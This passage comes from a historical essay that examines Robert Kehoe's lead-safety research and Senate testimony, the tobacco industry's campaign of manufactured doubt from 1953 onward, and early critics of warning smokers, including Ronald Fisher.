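Another man, S.W., took 0.3 milligrams a day on top of the lead in his diet. His urine showed a barely detectable increase and his blood showed none. Kehoe estimated that S.W. was accumulating about 8 milligrams a year and judged this insignificant, probably for a lifetime. He concluded that an adult could swallow 0.6 milligrams a day, about twice what Americans typically consumed, for many years without danger. But M.R. had gained about 30 milligrams a year with no sign of slowing down, and Kehoe said this would be dangerous if it continued.

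The experiments were careful and remain useful for understanding how the body handles lead, but they did not show that typical levels were safe. If a person excretes as much lead as he takes in, the amount in his body stays steady, but it can still be enough to harm him.

Kehoe's experiments were also too imprecise to rule out a slow buildup. Scientist and Citizen (1968), a magazine that a St. Louis committee published to explain scientific disputes to the public, put the lead in an average American adult's body at about 200 milligrams. Someone who reached that total over 40 years would have retained only 0.014 milligrams a day. Kehoe could not directly measure how much lead people absorbed from the air, and his calculations ranged from 0.007 to 0.045 milligrams a day, so he could easily have missed a gain of 0.014. He conceded in his lectures that some slight accumulation might be occurring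 that was too small to detect. Other researchers had already reported, correctly, that lead built up with age. Kehoe answered them with bones from eight dead people, which he admitted were too few to settle the matter.

### Thresholds for blood and air

A threshold is a level of exposure below which a substance is said to do no harm. Kehoe set the threshold for lead at 0.08 milligrams per 100 grams of blood, or roughly 80 µg/dL. He told the senators that he had never seen lead poisoning begin below that level, in a child or an adult. He said most people above it did not fall ill either, so it marked the point where the most susceptible began to get sick.

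Health authorities in the United States now follow up any child with 3.5 µg/dL or more to find the source of exposure. This threshold is less than a twentieth of Kehoe's figure, and unlike him, they do not present it as a safe limit. The average American of the 1960s had about 25 µg/dL, roughly seven times the current threshold for children.

Kehoe's threshold was so high because he counted people as poisoned only if they had symptoms or other signs that a skillful and experienced physician could detect. With that definition he was probably close to right about adults. But a physician examining one child cannot tell whether lead has lowered the child's IQ score by a few points. Detecting that effect requires comparing groups of children, as Needleman did in 1979. Kehoe's evidence also came mostly from factory workers. He cited thirty years of observation in which workers below the threshold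 had shown no poisoning and no shortening of life. These were adults fit enough for industrial work, so observing them could reveal little about lead's effects on infants.

Nriagu reports that Kehoe used chamber studies to estimate that air could safely contain about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic meter. The three-city survey found averages of 1.4 in Cincinnati, 1.6 in Philadelphia and 2.5 in Los Angeles. Readings reached 14 in heavy Cincinnati traffic and 25 on a Los Angeles freeway, still far below Kehoe's estimate of a safe level.

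A limit for factories can't simply be applied to a city, though, because workers leave the factory after their shifts, while residents breathe city air around the clock. A person who breathed 20 cubic meters of air a day, with 100 micrograms of lead per cubic meter, would inhale 2 milligrams of lead daily. By Kehoe's own estimate, the body absorbs somewhat less than half of the lead it inhales, so up to 1 milligram a day would enter the blood. M.R., whose dose Kehoe considered dangerous in the long run, had absorbed at least 0.12 milligrams a day. Continuous exposure at the supposedly safe level could therefore have given someone about eight times that amount.

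Kehoe told the subcommittee that the public needed a separate standard, because people who breathe lead all day and all week have no time away from it to excrete the excess. He was still working on that standard in June 1966. Two men in his laboratory had been breathing air with a low concentration of lead, without a definite response, and the next experiment, with more lead, had not begun. He nevertheless told the senators that there was "no reasonable basis for anxiety" about lead in the country's air.

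### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, the Caltech geochemist, built a laboratory with filtered air to keep stray lead out of his samples. His staff wore gowns and masks, and he purified the water and chemicals. Needleman explains that other lead researchers, including Kehoe, had worked with contaminated reagents, instruments and air, which raised all their readings. This makes different samples look more alike. If one sample contains 1 unit of lead and another contains 100, and the laboratory adds 50 to each, the measured difference shrinks from a hundredfold to about threefold.

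In September 1965 Patterson published "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man" in the *Archives of Environmental Health*. He objected to the word "normal" because it ran together two different things. The typical level is what people have now, and the natural level is what they would have without industrial lead. Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from October 1965, gives his estimates of how much lead people absorbed under each condition:

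| Source | Natural (micrograms absorbed per day) | Typical (micrograms absorbed per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 in cities, 1 in the country |
| Tobacco, 1½ packs a day | – | 10 |

A nonsmoker in a city would thus absorb about 30 times the natural amount of lead. Patterson estimated that people's bodies already held about 100 times the natural amount, or about 200 milligrams instead of 2. Nriagu reports that Patterson put the preindustrial concentration in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic meter, compared with more than 1.0 in cities at the time, a rise of about 2,000-fold. Kehoe had supposed that the two concentrations were roughly comparable.

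In 1965 the figure of 100 was an inference, because nobody had yet measured a human body free of industrial lead. Patterson compared how much of other metals, such as calcium, strontium, barium and mercury, occurred in the environment and in people, and used the pattern to work out how much lead a body ought to contain. Kehoe found this unconvincing, and complained that nobody had detected two of the metals, germanium and thallium, in ordinary human bodies. This was a fair complaint about an indirect method, but Patterson later supported the estimate with direct measurements of ancient mummies buried in sand, tuna from deep water and layers of Greenland ice. If anything, he had been too cautious. Based on Chen and colleagues' preindustrial figure, the average American of 1965 had about 1,500 times the natural level of lead in the blood.

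Patterson went further and wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult" (quoted in Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out*). His measurements showed that people had far more lead in their bodies than their ancestors, but did not prove that it made them ill. He argued that human physiology had developed when there was very little lead, and that average blood levels were already close to those at which doctors recognized poisoning. This was a good reason to suspect harm and to stop treating the typical level as evidence of safety, but researchers still had to look for the harm.

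The journal's editor had asked Kehoe to review the paper. Kehoe called Patterson's inferences "remarkably naive" and said he was woefully ignorant of biology, but recommended that the journal print the article, partly because it would expose Patterson's faults and partly because the issue "cannot be 'swept under the rug'". Kehoe accepted that people had changed the face of the Earth and the chemistry of their own bodies. He asked whether human physiology was flexible enough to cope, and thought that it was in the case of lead.

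### The Muskie hearings

Both men testified in June 1966 before a Senate subcommittee on air and water pollution chaired by Edmund Muskie of Maine. The Senate's record, *Air pollution* (1966), lists five days of hearings. Surgeon General William Stewart had already told the senators that low levels of lead might have subtle but serious effects, especially on children and pregnant women.

Kehoe testified on June 9. He said nobody had investigated any other air pollution problem so intensively, or "with such definitive results", and that lead no longer belonged in "the realm of urgency". Muskie had to ask him several times whether it would be good for public health to replace lead with a clearly nontoxic substitute that did the same job. Kehoe replied that he could not assume such a substitute existed, because "we must investigate every material that we introduce into our environment" and there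 might be unknown effects. He finally said he would gladly trade any risk for the certainty of safety.

Although it makes some sense to prefer a hazard studied for forty years to an unstudied one, Kehoe's two positions both favored the product already on the market. The Kehoe rule had let companies sell TEL until someone proved harm, but Kehoe now wanted any replacement to pass an investigation first.

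Muskie then asked whether more cars would mean more lead in the air. Kehoe answered that the lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War, mainly because people burned coal more cleanly, and that new roads spread the traffic out. Muskie compared this to filling an empty river basin, where the low spots fill first but the water eventually gets deep enough to drown people. Under further questioning, Kehoe agreed that the total lead in the atmosphere would rise with the number of cars. He also said that thirty years without visible trouble "does not tell us one thing" about what would happen if lead rose above past levels. This was a large concession, because American use of lead in gasoline was still growing and the country was heading toward levels that his data did not cover.

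Needleman presents Kehoe as a man of unlimited confidence, and much of the transcript supports this, but one of Needleman's quotations is misleading. He has Muskie asking "But you are certain?" and Kehoe replying that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive. In the U.S. Senate transcript, Kehoe first answers "Not certain about it", and says he is speaking of probabilities and still has observations to make. Kehoe also agreed that doctors had reached no consensus on whether lead could do harm below the level of recognized poisoning. Harriet Hardy, a physician who testified the same morning, thought it could, and had cited studies of deaths among lead workers, kidney disease in Australia, and mental retardation in children who had never had identifiable lead poisoning.

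Patterson testified about a week later. He cited figures showing that lead was rising in Cincinnati's air, which came from the National Air Sampling Network and not from Kehoe's laboratory. Needleman adds that the laboratory had taken more of its early air samples at industrial sites, which alone could have produced the apparent decline. Patterson also compared the lead in people's blood, which was 0.17 parts per million in cities and 0.11 outside them, and attributed the difference to the air. City and country people differ in other ways, so the comparison was suggestive at best, but other researchers soon found that blood lead rose with the lead in the air.

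Patterson also rejected Kehoe's threshold. He said the body's response to a poison changes continuously as exposure changes, with "no abrupt change between a response and no response", and that classical lead poisoning was only the extreme end of that range. Asked whether it was logical to distinguish natural, typical and contaminated levels, he replied, "Not if your purpose is to sell lead." His harshest criticism was of the Public Health Service, which had conducted the three-city survey with the industry's laboratory and published a report that did not separate natural levels from typical ones. He told Muskie that health agencies violated their duties when they worked with an industry to decide whether its product endangered the public.

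The hearings did not settle whether ordinary exposure was harmful. Two years later, *Scientist and Citizen* reported that scientists broadly agreed on how much lead was in the environment, where it came from, and what effects large doses had. They still disagreed about whether the amount in people's bodies had risen in recent years and whether long exposure to small doses damaged health. The magazine said nobody could yet answer the last question clearly, and left the public to weigh an unknown risk to health against a known financial cost.

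### Kehoe's work in the factories

Historians usually treat Kehoe as the industry's man, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead* describes forty years of research "bought and paid for" by the companies. Nriagu is also a severe critic, but he calls Kehoe a "giant among occupational physicians" who greatly influenced the development of industrial hygiene. Kehoe was president of both the American Academy of Occupational Medicine and the American Industrial Hygiene Association.

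He earned much of that standing. Factory doctors had relied on vague symptoms and nonspecific tests, which often identified lead poisoning only after it had begun. Kehoe developed a program of regular blood and urine tests that could show a company early that a man was absorbing too much lead. He worked out practical details, such as having workers bathe and change before giving a sample, and advised testing men in the riskiest jobs as often as once a month. He reported that workers used to the program strongly resisted any cut in testing. He also told Muskie that people cared too little about the risks to industrial workers. But he did not want the law to set the testing schedule. He said he was tempted to condemn such rules as senseless, because they could not supply the judgment the work required.

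Factory work also helps to explain Kehoe's mistake about the public. For a plant doctor in the 1930s, setting a limit on blood lead that reliably kept men out of the hospital was a real achievement, and he could test a known group of workers and move them to other jobs. But Kehoe applied the same definition of poisoning, and the same threshold, to infants and whole cities.

Kehoe does not seem to have committed simple fraud. He published the data showing that M.R. kept accumulating lead, and he helped his strongest critic get into print. He told Muskie that the only open question about his results was whether he and his staff were "clever enough to be dishonest about this and get away with it". Muskie replied that he was questioning Kehoe's interpretation, not his honesty. This was the better criticism, because Kehoe could record every sample accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion.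 He had chosen contaminated people as his baseline and counted only visible illness as harm. An independent laboratory might have made different choices, but the United States had hardly any for most of those forty years.

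## Calling for more research: the tobacco companies after 1953

The cigarette makers never had a laboratory that dominated its field as Kehoe's did. By late 1953, independent scientists had linked cigarettes to cancer in studies of patients and mice. The companies could not keep this evidence from the public, so they offered to pay for more research.

### The meeting at the Plaza Hotel

Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, invited his competitors to the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The heads of nearly all the big cigarette companies came, but not the head of Liggett & Myers. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to December 14 and PBS's *A Council of War* to December 15. Both dates are probably right, because according to Trinity College's *Fake News* the executives met on the 14th and talked to the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton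 the next day.

PBS quotes two of the firm's memos. On December 15 the firm's staff noted that the executives wanted a campaign "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". On December 24 they described the link with cancer as "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nobody could "stop people from being interested in their health".

John Hill, who led the firm, already worked for the steel, oil and aircraft industries. He had given up smoking in the early 1940s for his health. In *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, the historian Brandt (2007) explains that Hill advised against simply denying the danger because readers knew what advertisers wanted and would discount their claims. Hill also thought it shortsighted to attack the researchers personally or to issue blanket assurances of safety. Scientists had a reputation for impartiality, so he wanted the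 companies to become a major sponsor of medical research. He set his staff to finding scientists who doubted the link, distrusted statistics or had proposed other causes of cancer.

Sponsoring research also helped the companies because it "implied that existing studies were inadequate or flawed", according to Brandt's book, quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*. It was also much safer than a denial, which new evidence could prove wrong. A company could keep promising research whatever the evidence showed, and few scientists would object to more money for science.

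### The "Frank Statement"

On January 4, 1954, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* ran as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers in 258 cities. It reached an estimated 43 million people, about a quarter of the American population. Fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations sponsored it.

The companies began their advertisement with the mouse experiments. They acknowledged that doctors of professional standing had run them, but said that cancer researchers did not regard the results as conclusive. This was fair, but the strongest evidence came from studies of people, which the companies mentioned only later and only as "statistics".

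The companies then credited several points to unnamed "distinguished authorities". One was that lung cancer had many possible causes. It does have several, but one can still account for most cases. Another was that the authorities did not agree on the cause, which was still partly true in January 1954.

The companies also said the authorities had found "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". Whether that was accurate depends on what counts as proof. If it requires a randomized experiment, there could be none, because nobody could make people smoke for thirty years. Some of the doubters the companies had in mind thought the charge against cigarettes might have merit and only wanted more research.

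The companies' most misleading point was that the statistics could apply "with equal force to any one of many other aspects of modern life". The 1950 studies compared lung cancer patients with controls who lived in the same modern world, so modern life in general could not explain why the patients smoked more. The objection would work against a graph of cigarette sales and lung cancer rising together, because sales of cars and radios rose too. Numerous scientists did question the statistics, as the companies said, and some were sincere, including the statistician Ronald Fisher, who began questioning them a few years later.

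The companies wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to cooperate closely with public health officials. They also pointed to past false alarms, writing that over 300 years critics had blamed tobacco for practically every human disease and had dropped the charges one by one for lack of evidence. A history of false alarms is a reason to check a new accusation carefully, but this one came with data on thousands of patients.

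Finally, the companies promised to fund research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). They said a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would run the research, advised by scientists with no interest in the cigarette business.

George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, went further in two speeches that year. He said that if the company had any knowledge that it was selling something harmful, "we would stop business tomorrow". Like Kehoe's 1925 promise, this pledge left open who would decide whether the product was harmful.

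### How the committee worked

Hill and Knowlton ran the committee, whose offices were one floor below the firm's own in the Empire State Building. The historian Karen Miller, quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo*, found the committee's early history "indivisible from the history of Hill and Knowlton". The companies chose the members of its scientific advisory board, and none of the original members was known to favor the view that cigarettes caused disease. Robert Hockett, whom the committee hired as associate scientific director, had been the first scientific director of a similar foundation set up by the sugar industry, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

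The board's first chairman was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist. In 1955 the television journalist Edward R. Murrow asked him what would happen if researchers found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. Little replied that "it would be made public immediately", and that people would then try to remove the substance. In 1957 he wrote that the industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" proved or disproved the charges.

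Little gave a different account under oath in 1960, when a smoker's case against the companies came to trial. He said that TIRC had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had ever proved that it caused cancer and such a study would be a waste of time. He refused to fund animal experiments because he thought they were relevant only to animals. The committee also did not sponsor epidemiology, the study of disease in populations.

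Each of these choices might have been defensible alone, but together they left no way to settle whether smoke was carcinogenic. Little wanted proof that it was before he would fund research into the question. He also dismissed experiments on animals, the companies had dismissed statistics about people in their advertisement, and direct experiments on people were impossible.

The committee did pay for a lot of other research, and many good scientists took its money. In March 1964, two months after the Surgeon General's report, it became the Council for Tobacco Research and announced that independent doctors and scientists would set its research policy. In a 1989 survey of scientists it funded, only one in six said their work had anything to do with understanding how smoking affects health, and a large majority believed that smoking caused serious and often fatal diseases.

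The council also had a separate stream of "special projects". Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions from 1966, and that special projects received at least $14.6 million between 1972 and 1991. Law firms paid for other studies themselves, on topics including genetic factors in lung disease and the effects of stress and low-protein diets on health.

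These were possible confounders, and scientists had good reason to study them. But a sponsor who pays only for studies of other causes will fill the journals with such studies, even if every one is accurate. Researchers have since built formal models of how this selection misleads careful readers. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), based on papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson and its affiliates, concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects.

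In an April 1978 memo quoted by Bero, Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote that the council had begun "as a public relations effort". He said it also met a legal responsibility and might help the industry respond quickly to its critics. The special projects, according to Pepples, were meant to find scientists and doctors who could testify in lawsuits or before legislators.

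### Two sides to every story

Journalists usually asked both sides of a dispute for their views, and the committee supplied an opposing side in the dispute over smoking. LitCharts' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee Quotes in Merchants of Doubt* quotes the book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who write that the industry convinced the mass media that responsible reporters had an obligation to present the "debate". A reporter who followed this rule would give similar weight to a study of thousands of patients and a committee spokesman's reply, and readers could reasonably conclude that scientists were evenly split.

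Hill and Knowlton also ran a newsletter, with items such as "Lung Cancer Found in Non-Smoking Nuns", and helped authors produce books with titles such as *Smoke Without Fear*. The first industry-sponsored book appeared in 1960 and drew favorable press coverage, according to *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*.

The headline about nuns could be true without counting against the link between smoking and lung cancer. At the Surgeon General's relative risk of 10.8, a country with equal numbers of smokers and nonsmokers would still have about one in twelve of its lung cancer deaths among nonsmokers (1 ÷ 11.8), so a publicist looking for such cases would always find them.

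The committee's staff knew the evidence they were disputing very well. *The state of knowledge regarding tobacco harm, 1920-1964* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2006) used once-confidential documents to compare TIRC's reviews of studies of smoking and disease with those of the U.S. Public Health Service and related groups. It found that TIRC's reviewing was unbiased and reasonably comprehensive. From 1956, TIRC's members received summaries an average of 2.3 months after a study was published. The two sides reviewed similar evidence but made significantly different public statements about it. A companion paper, *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm* (Forster, Bowden and colleagues), assessed the committee's reviews from 1954 to 1964 with techniques from health services research and also judged their quality favorably.

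These findings complicate the common description of TIRC as a mere front, because somebody there was doing competent scholarly work. They also mean ignorance cannot explain the committee's public statements. They do not prove the statements were dishonest, since two people can read the same studies and disagree about whether they amount to proof. The companies' private papers are better evidence of whether the statements were honest.

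### Private papers and public statements

Leaks, lawsuits and a 1998 settlement between the companies and 46 states made millions of internal documents public. Some can be compared with what the industry told the public at about the same time. The 1957 and 1961 press releases below are among those that government lawyers listed in *The Defendants Caused the Charged Mailings and Wire Transmissions*, part of their proposed findings for a later lawsuit.

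| Years | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviews 78 papers and finds that studies of patients "tend to confirm" the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer | Paul Hahn of American Tobacco: "no proof of lung cancer in any person traceable to tobacco" |
| 1956–1957 | Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, calls for removing polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, some of them carcinogens, from smoke | TIRC: scientists have "generally concluded" that benzopyrene, one of these compounds, cannot cause cancer in smokers |
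| 1958–1959 | A British American Tobacco scientist reports that, with one exception, the experts visited in North America believe smoking causes lung cancer | Lorillard's chairman: "I believe in the innocence of our products" |
| 1961 | A Liggett & Myers memo lists cancer-causing, cancer-promoting and poisonous materials in tobacco | The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group: recent findings "weaken rather than support" the charge |
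| 1962–1963 | Rodgman calls the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant" | Reynolds, to a schoolteacher: medicine has been "unable to establish" a direct causal link with any disease |
| 1978 | A Lorillard scientist writes that the habit "can never be safe" | A Philip Morris booklet: "cigarettes have never been proven unsafe" |

Lawyers suing the companies selected many of the private papers that historians quote, so those papers are not a random sample. A company's president also did not necessarily share its chemist's opinion. Edwin Jacob, a lawyer for the industry, recalled that many officials in 1953 thought the charges would eventually prove false, and the men who met at the Plaza Hotel may have believed what they published. Teague himself called the animal tests inconclusive.

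That defense gets weaker every year after 1953. In the same 1962 report, Rodgman wrote that Reynolds had left much of its data on smoke unpublished because the data concerned carcinogens or patentable material. Little had promised on television that such findings would be made public immediately. Company scientists published few papers at all. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a search of a large database of journals found only five articles up to 1966 with an author at a tobacco company, compared with 575 for 2021 alone. The real number up to 1966 was probably higher, because records that old often omit authors' employers.

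The most famous private document is a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal for cigarette advertisements that would answer the health charges. "Doubt is our product", its author wrote, because doubt was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and also a way of "establishing a controversy". SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* guesses that the author was Robert Pittman, who supervised brand marketing. The company later developed Kool advertisements with text about smoking and disease, and tested them on focus groups.

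The memo's author hoped that a controversy would create an opening for "the real facts about smoking and health", so the memo isn't quite the confession of lying that people often take it for. The first objective listed in a companion document is to remove the "false conviction" that cigarettes cause lung cancer. The writers may well have believed that this conviction was false. But they were still planning manufactured doubt, which is uncertainty that an interested party deliberately creates or enlarges to delay warnings, rules or lawsuits. A company can do this while sincerely believing its product is safe, so the executives' sincerity would not clear them of it.

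In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, told its president that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and encouraging "objective scientific research as the only way to resolve the question". Panzer thought this had worked in court and in politics but was failing with the public, who needed "ready made credible alternatives". He proposed two real scientific hypotheses, which he had chosen for their usefulness: that smokers differed from nonsmokers by constitution, and that many factors caused the diseases blamed on smoking.

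### The 2006 judgment

In September 1999 the US government filed a civil suit against the major cigarette makers and two of their joint organizations under a federal racketeering law. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury from September 2004 to June 2005, and on August 17, 2006, she issued an opinion of more than 1,600 pages.

Kessler found that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than 50 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She also found that they had suppressed research, destroyed documents, manipulated nicotine to maintain addiction and misled smokers about low-tar cigarettes, and that the industry's lawyers had played an "absolutely central role". She held Philip Morris, its parent Altria, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and British American Tobacco liable.

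She found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market, and she cleared Liggett. The companies had argued that their conduct was sometimes questionable but never fraudulent.

The remedies were modest. The government had originally sought $280 billion of the companies' profits, but an appeals court ruled during the trial that the racketeering law allowed a judge only to prevent future fraud. Kessler banned descriptions such as "light" and "mild". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* lists five topics on which she ordered the companies to publish corrections, including the health effects of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*, the companies also had to keep making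 documents from smoking lawsuits public for 15 years.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that an appeals court upheld part of the judgment in 2009 and that the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2010. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* recounts that the corrections did not run in newspapers and on television until 2017 and 2018. A further order put them on signs in about 200,000 shops from October 2023, nearly seventy years after the "Frank Statement".

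### What smokers believed

In a Gallup poll in January 1954, the month of the advertisement, 41% of Americans said smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. By September 1999 the figure had risen to 92%. Smokers were slow to accept the evidence. In a 1970 study sponsored by Reynolds, 68% of smokers answered "true" or "don't know" to the statement that smoking in moderation was safe. In 1977 the psychologist Martin Fishbein told the Federal Trade Commission that almost half of smokers had not fully accepted that smoking was dangerous.

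The polls cannot show how much of this the companies caused, because no group of Americans heard the warnings without also being exposed to the campaign. The questions also differed from poll to poll, and people who answered "don't know" did not necessarily believe that cigarettes were safe. Smokers had their own reasons for optimism too. Many expected to quit before they fell ill and underestimated how hard quitting would be.

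There is even less evidence about behavior. Cigarette sales per adult kept rising for nine years after the advertisement and peaked the year before the Surgeon General's report. That timing is consistent with smokers waiting for an official conclusion, in which case each year of apparent controversy would have benefited the companies. But advertising, filters and addiction also affected sales, and nobody has isolated the campaign's effect.

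The tobacco industry knew that many of its customers were poorly informed about the risks of smoking, because it paid for some of the polls that showed this. When smokers sued, its lawyers argued that people had always known the risks, while the same companies were telling the public that nobody had proved there were any.

### Second-hand smoke

From the 1970s, concern about passive smoking threatened the companies. If cigarettes harmed the people around smokers, governments would have a reason to ban smoking in workplaces and restaurants, and smokers could no longer say they risked only their own health. In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, advised the Tobacco Institute that the long-run answer was to develop and publicize "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that passive smoking was harmless. Roper assumed this result before anyone had done the research. Notes of a 1988 industry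 meeting in London, which Bero quotes, describe a plan for teams of scientists in key countries "to keep the controversy alive".

That year three American companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Between 1989 and 1993 it spent $11.2 million on projects that a scientific board reviewed, and 70% of these examined pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It spent another $4 million on projects that tobacco executives approved themselves, and almost two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke. One of the center's studies concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean with moderate smoking. A congressional subcommittee later found that someone had altered and fabricated the study's data.

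The companies also challenged the most influential study in the field, the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama's 1981 report of a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. They objected that some women who say they have never smoked really have, a problem known as misclassification. Since smokers tend to marry smokers, such women would be more common among smokers' wives, and harm from their own smoking could be mistaken for harm from their husbands'.

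This was a legitimate hypothesis, and the companies paid for a study in Japan to test it. But a law firm managed the project, an industry scientist supervised it, and the companies did not want either named as an author. An industry consultant published the results as sole author. E. Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, had kept the data and reported years later that the published analysis left out results that did not support misclassification, and that using the full data changed the conclusion.

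Deborah Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. The odds of concluding that it was harmless were 88 times as high for authors with tobacco industry ties as for other authors. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, but even the low end is large. A review's quality and whether it had been peer reviewed made no detectable difference. The result does not show that money changed anyone's mind, because the companies could have hired people who already agreed with them. Either way, the effect on a reader trying to judge the state of the science would be much the same.

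### "Sound science"

In 1992 the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen. The companies criticized how the agency had chosen studies and analyzed them. Bero, a severe critic of the industry, accepts that some of these criticisms were valid and led the EPA to improve its report. But the volume of comments the agency had to consider probably delayed the report. The companies then challenged the report in court on procedural grounds, which left its validity in doubt until 2002.

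The tobacco companies also tried to change the rules for judging evidence. In the early 1990s they began campaigns for "sound science" and "good epidemiological practice", and worked with the chemical, petroleum and plastics industries. The Chemical Manufacturers Association wrote the first draft of the epidemiological standards. In Philip Morris's version, governments would disregard any relative risk below 2 as too weak to justify action.

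Cornfield's argument gives scientists reason to be more suspicious of small relative risks, but using the rule as a fixed cutoff would exclude much real harm. At a relative risk of 2, the exposure explains half of the cases among exposed people, so governments would have to ignore any exposure that explained less than half of them. A large European study published in 1998 found a 16% higher risk of lung cancer in nonsmokers married to smokers, a relative risk of 1.16. That is below the cutoff, as are the estimates of 1.16 to 1.41 for lead's effect on deaths from heart disease.

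A small relative risk can still mean many deaths if the disease is common or the exposure is widespread. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a disease kills 10 in every 100,000 unexposed people a year. If 50 million people are exposed at a relative risk of 1.16, the exposure kills 800 of them a year. Under Philip Morris's rule, even a perfect study showing this would not count.

Philip Morris had not secured the rule in the European Union by 2000. British American Tobacco tried another route there, which Katherine Smith, Anna Gilmore and Gary Fooks describe in Bero's chapter. Its managers wrote in 1995 that legally required "structured risk assessment" would "remove the possibility" of smoking restrictions based on claims of risk. Advisers warned the company that a campaign with visible ties to tobacco would probably fail, so it worked through a Brussels think tank and recruited oil, chemical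 and pharmaceutical companies. Their lobbying contributed to treaty changes in 1997 under which the European Commission was to consult widely and minimize burdens on business.

In the United States, the industry quietly helped bring about two laws that Congress added to spending bills and passed without hearings. One, in 1998, let anyone request the data behind federally funded studies. The other required federal agencies to set quality standards for the information they published. Access to data is good for science. Yano, for example, could correct the Japanese study only because the original data had survived. But the laws applied to government-funded research, and companies could still keep the data from their own studies private.

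## Scientists and officials who feared alarming smokers

Scientists and officials outside the tobacco industry also objected to frightening smokers. Some did so before the tobacco companies began their campaign, and a few had better arguments than any in the "Frank Statement".

### The "alarmists" of 1950

In May 1950, the month Wynder and Graham published their study of lung cancer patients, the American magazine *Coronet* ran *The Facts About Cigarettes and Your Health* by Mattison and Schneider (1950). They complained that "alarmists", "scaremongers" and "prophets of doom" were scaring fifty million Americans who enjoyed cigarettes. After going through some 50 pounds of medical books and journals, they concluded that nobody could say "with the absolute accuracy demanded by scientific standards" whether smoking was bad for people, good for them or neither.

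Some of their criticism was sound. In 1938 Raymond Pearl of Johns Hopkins University had reported on 6,813 men, among whom nearly twice as many smokers as nonsmokers died between the ages of 30 and 50. Mattison and Schneider pointed out that heavy smokers often drank heavily too, or worked in dangerous or stressful jobs. Their objection that the people in such studies did not represent the whole American population was weaker, because testing whether smoking causes a disease requires smokers and nonsmokers who are otherwise alike, not a representative sample of the country.

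The two writers were much less strict with evidence that favored cigarettes. They thought moderate smoking was evidently harmless because Americans were living longer than in 1900 and smoking far more. But death rates can fall because fewer people die of infections, even while smoking kills more. The writers also relied on government experiments in which mice breathed smoke, or had tar painted on their skin, and did not get cancer. Wynder and Graham's mouse experiment of 1953 gave the opposite result.

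Doll and Hill were more consistent in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). They wrote that lung cancer, smoking and air pollution had all increased over the same fifty years, and that such trends could be "no more than suggestive", which was why they had questioned patients.

### Fisher's objection to publicity

Ronald Fisher was a much more formidable critic. He had worked out the theory of the randomized experiment and was a leading geneticist. In June 1957 Britain's government-funded Medical Research Council concluded that smoking was a direct cause of lung cancer. The *British Medical Journal* then called for warning the public of the hazard "by all the modern devices of publicity".

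In a letter to the journal, Fisher (1957), *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, replied that this was what some researchers feared. He said recent wars had shown how unscrupulously frightened people used such devices. He thought the real menace was "the original creation of states of frantic alarm", and called tobacco a "mild and soothing weed". He accepted that the early studies had made a good case for further investigation, but believed that overconfidence was now hindering research that might settle the question.

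In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) objected to a public campaign against smoking on ethical grounds. He thought it perfectly rational for a man to give up smoking as insurance against a danger he could not assess. But it was "not quite so much the work of a good citizen" to use public money to frighten perhaps a hundred million smokers "without knowing for certain that they have anything to be afraid of". He wrote that many smokers were not very clever or strong-minded, and that a campaign would leave them afraid of a habit they could not break.

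Fisher was right that a government should be more careful about a national campaign than a man needs to be about his own habits, but certainty is too high a standard. His argument also has a gap, because a smoker can quit as a precaution only if somebody has told him there may be a danger. According to *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection* (Berridge, 2006), Fisher thought people should have the data and draw their own conclusions. A calm official notice that set out the evidence and its weaknesses would have let them do so.

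### Two other explanations

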